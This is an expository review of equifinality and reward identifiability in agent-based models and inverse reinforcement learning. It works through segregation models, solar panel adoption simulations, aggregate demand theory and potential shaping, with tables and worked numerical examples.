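Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, tested whether their method could recover rewards by simulating a flock of 200 agents that were penalised for heading in a different direction from their neighbours. The penalty was 0 for an aligned agent, 2.5 for one about 10 degrees off, 4 at 20 degrees and 5 beyond that. Agents were also penalised for departing from how they would move without any preferences. From 100 steps of movement, the method recovered the relative long-run penalty for each angle. The estimates were less certain for large angles because agents were rarely that far out of alignment.

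This was a favourable test, since the method was given a correct description of how the agents would move without preferences, and the agents did minimize costs of the assumed form. Schafer and colleagues then applied the method to captive guppies and found that the fish value moving together more than heading for shelter. There are no true costs to check this result against for guppies, so it depends on assuming that the fish weigh costs in the same way as the simulated flock.

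### Rewards as fingerprints in a pandemic

Inferred rewards can also usefully describe agents, whether or not they are the agents' true goals. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) found that reward functions worked well for sorting agents into types in two simple decision problems. *Identifying Correlates of Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Simulation Models* (Dadgostari, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) tried this on a much larger scale, in a simulation of a Covid-like epidemic among 4,000 synthetic residents of Charlottesville, Virginia.

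Over 75 simulated days, each person repeatedly decides whether to go to a planned activity or stay at home, whether to wear a mask and whether to keep a distance from others. The probability of each choice depends on what the person has recently seen, such as the share of people who have symptoms or wear masks. Dadgostari and colleagues wrote three versions of this rule, called risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking. For each person, they inferred a reward function with 440 weights, using an algorithm that does not require a model of how actions change situations. They then trained classifiers to identify people's characteristics, either from these weights or from the raw record of decisions.

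A decision tree identified the rule each person followed more accurately from the reward weights than from the raw records. When age and household size determined the rule, the tree was correct for 89 per cent of people using the weights and 70 per cent using the raw records. When Dadgostari and colleagues assigned the rules arbitrarily, the figures were 64 and 52 per cent.

In a third version of the simulation, everyone followed the same risk-neutral rule. If the inferred reward weights measured only people's attitudes, they should have been much the same for everyone. Yet the decision tree could identify a person's age group from the weights with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 41 per cent from the raw records. Dadgostari and colleagues explain that age affects where people go and whom they meet, and therefore what they respond to. The weights are therefore useful for telling people's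 behaviour apart, but they are a poor measure of what people want because they mix preferences with circumstances. A researcher who did not know how the simulation worked might have wrongly concluded that old and young people had different attitudes to risk.

Dadgostari and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to understand why the weights help the classifiers so much. They recommend testing more interpretable algorithms on simulations whose agents explicitly pursue goals.

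### Learning what different agents value

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind. In its framework, all agents in a society agree on what values such as comfort or sustainability mean but give them different weights. The method first learns the meanings from examples in which experts state how much better one course of action serves a value than another does. It then infers each agent's weights from that agent's behaviour, using a version of Ziebart and colleagues' method.

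The first test simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise who weigh *professionalism*, or following good practice, against *proximity*, or saving lives above all else. The six agents' weights ranged from all professionalism to all proximity. The method recovered every weight to within about 0.002, even when it had to use its own slightly inaccurate definitions of the two values.

In the second test, drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The method reproduced all ten drivers' routes perfectly, but it did not always find the right weights for these three criteria. The table shows five of the drivers, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

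| True weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |

The last driver does not care about sustainability, but the method estimated the driver's weight on it at about 15 per cent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to the correlation between fuel use and travel time, since a road that saves one tends to save the other. The drivers' trips reveal little about their values. The last driver and the one who cares equally about all three values had nearly identical average fuel use, comfort and travel time, although one gives efficiency twice the weight the other does.

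How the agents chose their actions probably mattered too. The simulated firefighters were noisily rational, so the frequency of their less preferred actions gave information about their weights, as the cyclist's 20 days on the direct route did. The drivers always took the best route, which shows that it was better than the alternatives but not how much better.

Both tests were also easier than a real application would be, because the agents' goals had exactly the assumed form and the algorithm worked from their complete policies instead of a limited sample of trips. Even so, when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of routes, including poor ones that no driver would choose, errors in the weights learned for the last driver led to the wrong preference in 5 per cent of cases.

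## Why different rules produce the same social pattern

In a hypothetical town, 100 people with equal incomes spend all their money on bread and wine. In one version, everyone spends half their income on each. In another, 50 people buy only bread and the other 50 buy only wine. Half the town's money goes on bread and half on wine in both versions, so total sales of each are the same at any given prices. A merchant who knew only the totals could not tell whether everyone had the same balanced tastes or each person wanted only one of the goods.

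Adding up individual behaviour loses information because many different populations have the same total. If we know only that 50 of a town's 100 people bought bread today, there are about 10²⁹ possible lists of buyers. Individual receipts would help distinguish between these possibilities. *Equifinality* is the general term for different rules or settings producing the same observable output.

Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, state that for any large-scale behaviour, infinitely many individual rules will produce it perfectly. This is partly trivial, since one can always add steps to a rule that have no effect. The problem is serious when the rules make individuals behave differently. Chesney and colleagues compare such cases to a loaded die that lands on six too often on flat ground but gives even results when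 thrown against a certain slope. An observer who saw only the results would think the die was fair. Similarly, a wrong assumption about agents' goals can cancel out a wrong assumption about their surroundings.

### Segregation among people who want to mix

Schelling's households are as happy among their own kind as in an evenly mixed neighbourhood, but a segregated map doesn't rule out even a population that prefers mixing.

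Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, gave every agent a utility function that is highest when exactly half the neighbours share the agent's colour. An agent with eight neighbours has a utility of 0 if none share its colour. Utility rises by 0.25 with each like neighbour to 1 at four, then falls by 0.1 with each additional one to 0.6 at eight. The board has no empty squares, so agents move by swapping homes in randomly chosen pairs. One agent can pay the other to agree, so only their combined utility matters. A swap is more likely the more it would raise that combined utility, according to the formula for noisily rational choice.

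Zhang proved that a swap raises the two agents' combined utility only if it reduces the number of black–white neighbouring pairs on the board. Suppose a white agent has two white neighbours and a black agent elsewhere has two black neighbours, so each has a utility of 0.5. After they swap, each has six neighbours of its own colour, which is more than it prefers, but its utility rises to 0.8. The board then has eight fewer black–white pairs.

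Suppose a white agent with seven white neighbours would prefer a home with five. Swapping homes with the black agent who lives there would raise the white agent's utility from 0.7 to 0.9. But the black agent would go from three black neighbours to one, and that agent's utility would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. The loss is greater than the gain, so the swap probably won't happen.

Swaps that increase segregation are therefore more likely than swaps that reduce it. If agents respond strongly enough to utility, the board eventually spends nearly all its time in the states with the fewest mixed pairs. Zhang's simulation of 10,000 agents began as a perfect chessboard, where everyone had the highest possible utility. A few chance swaps disrupted the pattern, and the colours ended up almost completely separated. The long-run result depends on agents preferring only like neighbours (a utility of 0.6)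 to no like neighbours (a utility of 0), not on how strongly they prefer an even mixture.

Zhang points to a similar gap between preferences and outcomes in real life. In a 1982 US survey, 55 per cent of black respondents said they would most like to live in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. In the 1990 census, at most 6 per cent of black residents in any of eight large metropolitan areas lived in a district that was 40 to 60 per cent black. The model shows that such segregation can occur even when people prefer mixed neighbourhoods.

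In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) changed only the utility function in their simulation. They placed ten agents of each type on a board of 25 squares. Each turn, one randomly chosen agent moved to the best available square. The table compares random boards with the results for three utility functions, each averaged over 1,000 runs of 100,000 turns. A cluster is a connected group of one type, so complete segregation means two clusters.

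| What agents want | Clusters | Like neighbours | Agents (of 20) with no unlike neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random placement) | 7.8 | 47% | 1.1 |
| At most half unlike neighbours, otherwise indifferent | 2.1 | 80% | 10.5 |
| Ideally half, and never more than half, unlike neighbours | 2.0 | 73% | 8.8 |
| Ideally half, with no bias towards either type | 5.0 | 50% | 0.1 |

Segregation was complete in 91 per cent of runs with indifferent agents and 98 per cent of runs with agents that prefer an even mixture but refuse to be outnumbered. An observer who counted clusters could easily misjudge which population was keener on mixing.

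The map still contains some information about the difference. On a board with 8,000 agents, Pancs and Vriend found that the border between the two types was fairly straight when agents were indifferent, because those near the border tended to drift into the interior. Agents who preferred an even mixture were drawn to the border, which became long and winding. Whether two goals produce the same pattern therefore depends on what the observer measures.

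### When the shape of the preference matters

On the board, agents with no bias towards their own type formed fewer clusters than random placement would produce, but they stopped well short of complete segregation. So some differences between utility functions show up even in a crude count of clusters. But this result depends on the space the agents live in. Pancs and Vriend also placed agents in a ring, where each has four neighbours on either side and a newcomer squeezes in between two others. They proved that complete segregation is then the only long-run outcome, even when agents have no bias. Once each type occupies one half of the ring, an agent who squeezes in at the border always has four neighbours of each type and lengthens its own type's half. An observer who applied the board result to a segregated ring would wrongly rule out unbiased agents.

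Sociologists have also argued about whether segregation requires a threshold, a share of unlike neighbours at which a household's satisfaction suddenly drops. Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare claimed in 2006 that it does. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007) report in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* that segregation largely disappeared from Bruch and Mare's simulations when households responded to small changes in ethnic composition, both with a straight-line function and with one based on empirical data. They dispute the conclusion that Schelling's result depends on thresholds. Bruch and Mare (2008) say in their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, that they too have since examined the role of random error.

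The effect of random error depends on the shape of the utility function. Suppose a noisily rational household is choosing between two homes, one with 11 similar neighbours out of 24 and the other with 12, and the choice formula multiplies utility by 5. If utility jumps from 0 to 1 when half the neighbours are similar, the household picks the better home 99 per cent of the time. If utility rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, the two homes differ by only 1/24, and the household picks the better one 55 per cent of the time. Segregation could therefore disappear under the straight-line function because noise outweighs small differences in utility, even if segregation doesn't require a threshold.

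Zhang's results support this explanation. Zhang's utility function has no sudden drop, yet it produces segregation when noise is low. Simulations that multiplied utility by less than 2 never reached Zhang's target level of segregation, while those that multiplied it by 4 always reached it fairly quickly. Zhang also notes that doubling every utility and halving the multiplier leaves the model unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell people with weak preferences who choose carefully from people with strong preferences who choose carelessly.

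### Rearranging a model of solar panels

A model's results also depend on which procedures it contains and the order in which it runs them. In *Structural Sculpting*, Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz (2025) varied both automatically. They started with an existing simulation in which households hear about solar panels from neighbours, friends and strangers and decide whether to adopt them. At each time step, the model runs through a list of 20 procedures, including one that arranges random encounters, one that updates what households know about the panels' complexity, and one that checks whether the savings are large enough.

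A search program added, removed or swapped procedures, leaving only the last two fixed. Schubotz and colleagues compared the resulting adoption curves with the real ones for the 12 Dutch provinces from 2012 to 2019. More than 10²⁰ lists of procedures were possible, and the search made 20,000 runs. All but 444 runs failed or produced no change in adoption. Almost 60 per cent of those 444 fitted every province well enough to pass.

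Schubotz and colleagues then picked three of the successful lists that were as different from one another as possible. They were up to 14 edits apart, and 16, 6 and 17 edits from the original. One had no random encounters, so a researcher could not tell from a good fit alone whether encounters with strangers play any part in the spread of solar panels.

However, the study probably overstates how many structures fit. The pass mark excluded only very poor fits. Schubotz and colleagues also compared the same simulated curves with all 12 provinces, although the provinces adopted solar panels at different rates. Among the runs that passed, the average error was about 14 for Zuid-Holland and 57 for Drenthe, so a run could pass for every province without matching each one closely. Their measure of fit also stretches the time axes of the two curves to align them, so the speed of adoption has little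 effect on the result.

Schubotz and colleagues also used a single set of numerical settings and only two random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a run. Some structures produced a changing curve with one seed and a flat line with the other. They present the study as a demonstration of the method and do not claim to show how Dutch households behave.

### One theory, three programs

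Taking the agents' rules from an established theory may not avoid this problem, because the theory may be stated only in words. For example, according to the theory of planned behaviour, which is popular in psychology, people's actions depend on their intentions, which in turn depend on their attitudes, the social norms around them and how much control they think they have over the situation. A modeller still has to decide how to turn each of these ideas into code.

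In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) tested how much those decisions matter. They simulated 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen who decide every six months whether to buy solar panels. They coded the theory three ways, one their own and two adapted from earlier studies, and used the same local data for all three.

| | How affordability enters the decision | How the household then decides | Final adoption |
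|---|---|---|---|
| Muelder and Filatova's own version | A random hurdle, which is easier with a higher income | Buys if utility is higher with panels than without | 91% |
| First adaptation | One of the components of utility | Buys if utility is higher with panels than without | 75% |
| Second adaptation | A hurdle based on income and how soon the panels pay for themselves | Buys if utility exceeds a fixed threshold | 58% |

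Adoption almost stopped after four or five steps in the two adapted versions but continued until step 28 in the other. The random hurdle probably explains the difference, because a household that fails once gets another chance six months later.

A simulation tests only a particular coding of a theory. If real adoption had reached 58 per cent, a researcher using the first program might have rejected the theory of planned behaviour, while one using the third might have considered it confirmed.

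Muelder and Filatova also let some households misjudge how soon the panels would pay for themselves. This hardly changed adoption in the first two versions. In the third, adoption rose from 58 per cent to between 82 and 98 per cent, depending on how the errors were distributed. With normally distributed errors it reached 90 per cent, almost the same as the 91 per cent in Muelder and Filatova's own version without errors.

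Two different accounts therefore predict almost the same final adoption but different effects from an information campaign. In one, households are already well informed, so the campaign would be pointless, while in the other many are too optimistic and telling them the truth would lower adoption to 58 per cent.

### How much economists can learn from totals

Economic theory shows how severe this loss of information can be. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. The excess demand of one person who maximises a utility function must obey strict consistency rules. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that almost none of these rules carry over to the total excess demand of many such people.

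Total excess demand must still satisfy three conditions. It changes smoothly as prices change, doubling all prices leaves it the same, and its value at any set of prices is zero because people spend exactly what they have. As long as no price is too close to zero, any function that meets these conditions is the total excess demand of some population of utility maximisers, with no more people than there are goods. These include functions in which demand for a good rises with its price. Data on total demand at different prices therefore provide almost no evidence about whether individuals are maximising anything, or about what they might be maximising.

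However, the theorem assumes that the observer sees only prices and total demand. In *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (1996), Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that the theory becomes testable again if the observer also knows each person's income, even without knowing what anyone bought.

Suppose Ann and Bob are the only consumers in an economy. In the first year there are 10 loaves of bread at $2 each and 2 bottles of wine at $1 each. In the second year there are 2 loaves at $1 each and 10 bottles at $2 each. They consume everything in both years. If we don't know their incomes, we can easily explain this by supposing that Ann wants only bread and Bob wants only wine, and that Ann had $20 of the total $22 in the first year but only $2 in the second.

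Now suppose we learn that Ann had $12 in both years. In the first year, she could spend at most $2 on wine, so she must have bought at least five loaves. In the second, she could spend at most $2 on bread, so she must have bought at least five bottles. Her second-year purchases would have cost at most $9 at first-year prices, so she could have bought them in the first year and had money left over, but she chose something else. Her first-year purchases would also have cost at most $9 at second-year prices, and she didn't choose them again. No fixed utility function under which more is better can explain both choices, so we can reject the theory for Ann without observing what she bought.

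Pierre-André Chiappori and colleagues went further in *Testable Implications of General Equilibrium Theory* (2004), showing that, under certain conditions, an observer who knows how market prices respond to changes in each person's resources can recover individual preferences. This requires much richer data than two years of prices, but not a record of everything each person does.

### Calibrating with finer data

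Agent-based modellers can also use more detailed data to recover some of what aggregation hides. Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, did this with a simulation of people walking indoors. Suppose we count only how many people are in each part of a room. If Anna walks from left to right while Ben walks from right to left, the final counts are the same as if both had stood still. Counting people in smaller areas may reveal the movement while they are crossing, and recording how far each person walked would reveal it.

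Choi and colleagues used three kinds of data: the number of grid cells each individual crossed, the number of people in each small cell over time, and the same counts for larger cells. They calibrated the model in successive rounds instead of matching everything at once, then chose the combinations of settings that remained accurate on test data. Working in rounds also reduces computation.

Their method narrows down the numerical settings of a model whose rules are already fixed. The same data could also help choose between rules, but only if those rules predict different individual movements. It also requires tracking individuals, which is much easier in a building than in a study of why a city became segregated over 50 years.

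### Keeping several rules

Epstein considers it an advantage to have several rules that all generate the target. *Inverse Generative Social Science* calls this "an embarrassment of riches" and compares it to weather forecasting, where several credible models of a hurricane together produce a cone of possible paths. Researchers can also use the competing rules to decide what data to collect next. In the solar panel example, the most useful data would be households' estimates of how soon the panels would pay for themselves, because the two explanations for 90 per cent adoption imply different estimates.

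The comparison with hurricane forecasting is only partly convincing. Forecasters see where each storm goes, so they can learn which models to trust. Researchers who evolve rules to explain a single historical pattern usually have no similar record of outcomes, and the rules they find depend on the building blocks they choose and how they search. So if 20 out of 23 rules give the same result, that does not make the result 87 per cent likely.

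A collection of rules is also hard to summarise. A researcher who estimates a numerical weight can report that it probably lies between 0.2 and 0.4, but Epstein argues that there is no useful way to measure how far apart two rules are. Without such a measure, nobody can say precisely whether a model's results hold after "a small change in rules".

It is hard to define how close two rules are. If rules count as close when they produce similar patterns, then by definition a small change in rules can never produce a large change in the pattern, and researchers want to find out whether it can. Writing each rule as a string of zeros and ones and counting the positions at which two strings differ is easy, but the count has little to do with what the rules mean, since a tiny change can turn a sensible rule into gibberish. Putting the rules in order instead of measuring distances doesn't help either,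 because there is no reason to prefer one order to another.

Epstein adds that economists have the same problem with utility functions. They can say what happens when a number in a formula changes slightly, but they have no agreed way to judge whether two types of formula are close.

Schubotz and colleagues' results support Epstein's argument. They measured each structure's distance from the original by counting edits, and found structures that worked well at both 6 and 17 edits, while other small changes stopped the model from working at all. They concluded that a useful measure of distance would have to take account of what the procedures do.

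A partial solution that avoids the circularity is to compare what an individual would do under two rules in each possible situation, without looking at the resulting social pattern. Two rules that differ in 1 per cent of situations are closer by this measure than two that differ in half of them. But the researcher still has to decide how much each situation counts. For example, a rule for evacuating a building in a fire and a rule for staying at one's desk lead to the same behaviour on almost every day of the year, but the researcher may want to give more weight to the day of a fire, when they differ.

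### Policies for 23 possible populations

A government sometimes has to act before anyone can collect the data that would identify the right rule. Isherwood, Koehler and Slater (2023), in *Using Evolutionary Model Discovery to Develop Robust Policies*, suggest looking for a policy that works under every rule that fits. They tested the idea on Epstein's model of rebellion, in which people rebel if

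grievance − (risk aversion × chance of arrest) > threshold.

Grievance falls as people come to see the government as more legitimate, and the chance of arrest rises with the number of police nearby.

Isherwood and colleagues ran this model 300 times and recorded the size, length and spacing of the rebellions. They then evolved alternative rules and scored each one by how far its rebellions differed from the recorded ones. Even the original rule produces different rebellions from run to run, because chance plays a part. To allow for this, they ran it another 300 times, scored those runs in the same way, and set the limit so that three-quarters of them scored at or below it. They kept 23 alternatives whose average score was within the limit.

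The simulated government can hire more police, pay for a campaign to improve its legitimacy, or do both within a budget. Under the original rule, nobody rebels once legitimacy exceeds 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, however few police there are. Under some of the alternatives, people still do. Five of the formulas do not include grievance, so the campaign has no effect on those populations. One of the five is

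(risk aversion)⁴ − chance of arrest > threshold.

Taken literally, this rule means that the people who most dislike risk are the most likely to rebel. That is hard to believe, but the rule produces rebellions much like those of the original. A government that acted on the rule would spend nothing on legitimacy. Isherwood and colleagues kept it, although it would be reasonable to discard such a rule as psychologically implausible before choosing a policy.

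The results are a weighted average across the populations, so a policy can look good even if it fails completely in a few of them. To guard against the worst case, a government would need to check each population separately.

Even a policy that worked in all 23 populations would be safe only if the real population resembled one of them. In all the listed formulas, a higher chance of arrest makes people less willing to rebel, so hiring more police looks dependable, but none of the formulas describes people whom a heavy police presence would provoke.

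## Why different utility functions produce the same choices

Detailed records of individuals avoid the information loss that comes from combining many people's data. Suppose an observer has watched one agent long enough to know its whole policy, and also knows how actions change the agent's situation, how much it discounts the future, and exactly how it turns rewards into choices. Many reward functions will still fit perfectly. Some differ only in their units, but others seem to describe people with very different tastes.

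### Constants and units

If every action in every situation earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of observation can rule out a constant reward if the agent is perfectly rational. A noisily rational agent with a constant reward would choose every action equally often, so if it chooses some actions more often than others, that is evidence against a constant reward.

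Changing the units of reward also makes no difference. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four situations. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a perfectly rational agent behaves the same with either set. For a noisily rational agent, as in Zhang's segregation model, researchers cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise, so they usually set the noise level to 1 and measure rewards against it.

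*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves an agent's best policy unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long the rewards continue. Suppose a woman walking home receives a reward of −1 each minute until she reaches her door. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1, so her best policy is now to keep walking instead of going home.

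### Potential shaping

A less obvious change adds different amounts to different actions. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, called its *potential*, and replace the reward *r* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*).

Here *s*′ is the next situation, E is again an average over chance events, and γ is the *discount factor* applied to later rewards. This change is called *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal.

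The potential works like a short loan. When the agent arrives in a situation, it receives that situation's potential, and it repays the same amount with its next action. (The loan arrives one step after the action that led to it, hence the γ.) Visiting a situation with a high potential therefore brings no net gain. The only payment that does not cancel is for the starting situation *s*₀, where the agent repays a loan it never received:

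[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

Every plan that starts in *s*₀ loses the same amount, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

The argument also works for noisily rational agents. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping shifts the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values, so the probabilities don't change.

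For example, a man spends each day at Home or Work, and can either stay where he is or switch. He gets a reward of 1.5 for staying at Home, 1 for staying at Work, and 0 for switching. His discount factor is 0.9. We give Home a potential of 0 and Work a potential of 10.

| Place and action | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 1.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.5 |
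| Home, switch | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Work, stay | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Work, switch | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

The man's best policy under both the original and the new rewards is to go home and stay there. The original rewards describe a man who likes both places and slightly prefers Home, while the new ones seem to describe a man who loves setting off for work and hates leaving it. Under the new rewards, setting off for work earns him 9 at once, but afterwards he must either stay at Work for no reward or lose 10 by leaving. Staying at Home for ever is worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.

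### When switching becomes unreliable

Now suppose that half of the man's attempts to switch fail and leave him where he was, but he gets the reward for switching either way. The table compares the total value of four plans. In the plans that involve moving, he keeps trying until he succeeds.

| Plan | Reliable switching, original rewards | Reliable switching, new rewards | Unreliable switching, original rewards | Unreliable switching, new rewards |
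|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Home: stay | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| At Home: move to Work and stay there | 9 | 9 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| At Work: stay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| At Work: move Home and stay there | 13.5 | 3.5 | 12.3 | −5.9 |

The two sets of rewards always lead to the same plan when switching is reliable, but to opposite plans when it is unreliable. With the original rewards, the man still goes home and stays there, but with the new ones he goes to Work and stays there. An observer who had inferred the new rewards would have predicted his behaviour perfectly until switching became unreliable, and then predicted it wrongly both at home and at Work.

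The reason is that the 9 was the present value of a guaranteed arrival at Work. If only half of attempts succeed, the amount that would leave his behaviour unchanged is 4.5. The new rewards are therefore 4.5 too high for each attempt to leave Home and 4.5 too low for each attempt to leave Work.

We could avoid this by making the extra reward depend on where the man ends up, so that he gets the 9 only if he reaches Work. This kind of shaping preserves the best policy however reliable switching is. But if rewards can depend on outcomes and switching always works, the man's behaviour is consistent with any reward for a failed attempt, because he never experiences one.

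Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An observer cannot tell how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. If the probabilities of those outcomes change, the action's average reward in the new environment could be any number. This problem disappears if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

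### All the rewards that fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function of this simpler kind that fits a noisily rational agent's policy π. With the noise level set to 1, they are

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)],

where *v*(*s*) is the long-run value to the agent of being in situation *s*. The observer can choose any values *v* at all. Each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy, and no other reward functions do.

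Different utility functions can produce the same choices because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than there are rewards. With two places and two actions, there are four unknown rewards. The policy gives only two independent numbers, the chances of leaving Home and of leaving Work, so two unknowns remain. In general, one unknown remains for each situation, however many actions are available.

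Suppose the man is noisily rational, and that he leaves Home on 20 per cent of the days he starts there and leaves Work on 60 per cent of the days he starts there. The table shows two of the reward functions that fit this behaviour.

| Place and action | Frequency | Reward if *v* is 0 at both places | Reward if *v* is 0 at Home and −10 at Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
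| Home, switch | 20% | −1.61 | 7.39 |
| Work, stay | 40% | −0.92 | −1.92 |
| Work, switch | 60% | −0.51 | −10.51 |

The two columns of rewards differ by 0, 9, −1 and −10, the same amounts as in the earlier example. Potential shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left in this case. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ones, such as positions and speeds.

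With *v* set to 0, each reward is the logarithm of a choice probability. A man with these rewards does not care where he will be tomorrow, so he would behave the same way if he never looked ahead. His choices are therefore consistent with both planning and indifference to the future. We can infer from them how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads.

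### Adding a second set of conditions

The observer can tell the two sets of rewards in the table apart if they can see how someone chooses when the future matters less. Suppose the man has a twin with the same rewards who ignores the future entirely. The twin leaves Home on 20 per cent of days if the first set is correct, and on more than 99.9 per cent if the second is.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are usually enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided they come from agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or from sufficiently different environments. Environments are different enough if no change in the values of situations, other than adding a constant, could have the same effect on the inferred rewards in both cases. Watching the man with both reliable and unreliable switching would meet this condition.

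There may also be no reward function that fits both policies, because they provide four choice probabilities but there are only three differences between the rewards to find. In that case, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, the man's tastes may have changed, or he may not choose the way the observer assumes.

A deadline can replace a second environment. If the man knows that the rewards will stop after tomorrow, his choice tomorrow depends only on immediate rewards, while his choice today also depends on where he will start tomorrow. Comparing the two choices shows how much more he values starting the last day in one place than in the other. Under Cao and colleagues' conditions, which include rewards that stay the same from day to day, two days are enough in this example.

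The observer could instead assume that the rewards depend only on the place. Staying and switching then differ only in where they lead, so the man should choose Work for the next day equally often from either place. But he chooses it on 20 per cent of days at Home and 40 per cent at Work, so no reward of this form fits, and the observer can reject the assumption. If both figures had been 20 per cent, a day at Home would have been worth 1.54 more than a day at Work.

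The conditions for these results are easier to meet in theory than in practice. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 are different enough for the theorem, but they produce such similar policies that a small error in the estimated frequencies could cause a large error in the estimated rewards. It is also hard to know that two people have the same reward function before finding out what it is.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

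Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Ambiguity is *representational* if the competing reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as when they differ only in units. They also count the constant reward as a representational case, since it is compatible with any behaviour. Ambiguity is *experimental* if the reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen.

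Suppose a perfectly rational man can move freely between home, work and a park, and always goes straight home and stays there. An observer can infer that he likes home best, but not whether he prefers work or the park. This ambiguity is experimental, meaning that an experiment could resolve it, in this case by locking him out of his home and seeing where he goes. No experiment could show whether his rewards for the three places are 1, 2 and 3 or 10, 20 and 30, because he would make the same choices with either set.

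Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can create any environment needs only a few experiments to remove all experimental ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single environment may not be enough, even with unlimited, idealised feedback.

These results cover perfectly rational agents whose rewards depend only on the situation. Cao and colleagues also allow rewards to depend on actions. They often need only two environments, because how often a noisy agent makes each choice shows how much better one action is than another. If the noise level is known, these frequencies also let them recover the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh do not recover.

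Whether experiments can expose potential shaping depends on what the man is rewarded for. If he gets 9 for trying to reach Work, making switching unreliable will reveal the shaping. If he gets 9 only for arriving, he will behave as he would under the original rewards in every environment, as long as he discounts the future at the same rate. The theorem about two environments doesn't help with rewards for outcomes because it assumes that each action has the same average reward in both environments, which is generally false when the reward depends on whether the action succeeds.

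### When exact recovery is unnecessary

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity in the reward matters only if it affects the reward's intended use. For a given use, they ask whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer.

Predicting the man's behaviour under unchanged conditions passes this test, and so does improving on that behaviour. A reward function inferred from a noisily rational agent is enough to work out what a perfectly rational agent would do in the same environment, because shaping never changes the optimal policy. But a reward function inferred from a perfectly rational agent is not enough to predict a noisily rational one, because the perfectly rational agent's behaviour contains no information about how much reward its mistakes would lose.

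*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that the difference in value between two plans is also the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, provided the discount factor and the effects of actions don't change. In the example with reliable switching, moving home from Work is better than staying there by 3.5 under both sets of rewards. The total values differ, however, with staying at Work worth 10 under one set and 0 under the other. The observer therefore knows how much the man would gain by leaving but not how well off he is at Work.

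The same source shows that the observer can predict what happens if an option is removed. The observer can also predict the effect of a known change in costs. If every switch now costs a fare worth 1 unit, subtracting 1 from the shaped reward for switching gives a shaped version of the true reward with the fare included, so both rewards predict the same choices.

Economists often want predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. Because the tax has varied little, past data could not show how people would respond to a much lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated alternatives. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, increase the revenue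 from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Potential shaping would not affect a prediction about a tax that only changes the cost of each choice, but it could affect a prediction about a reform that made cars last longer, because that would change what each choice leads to.

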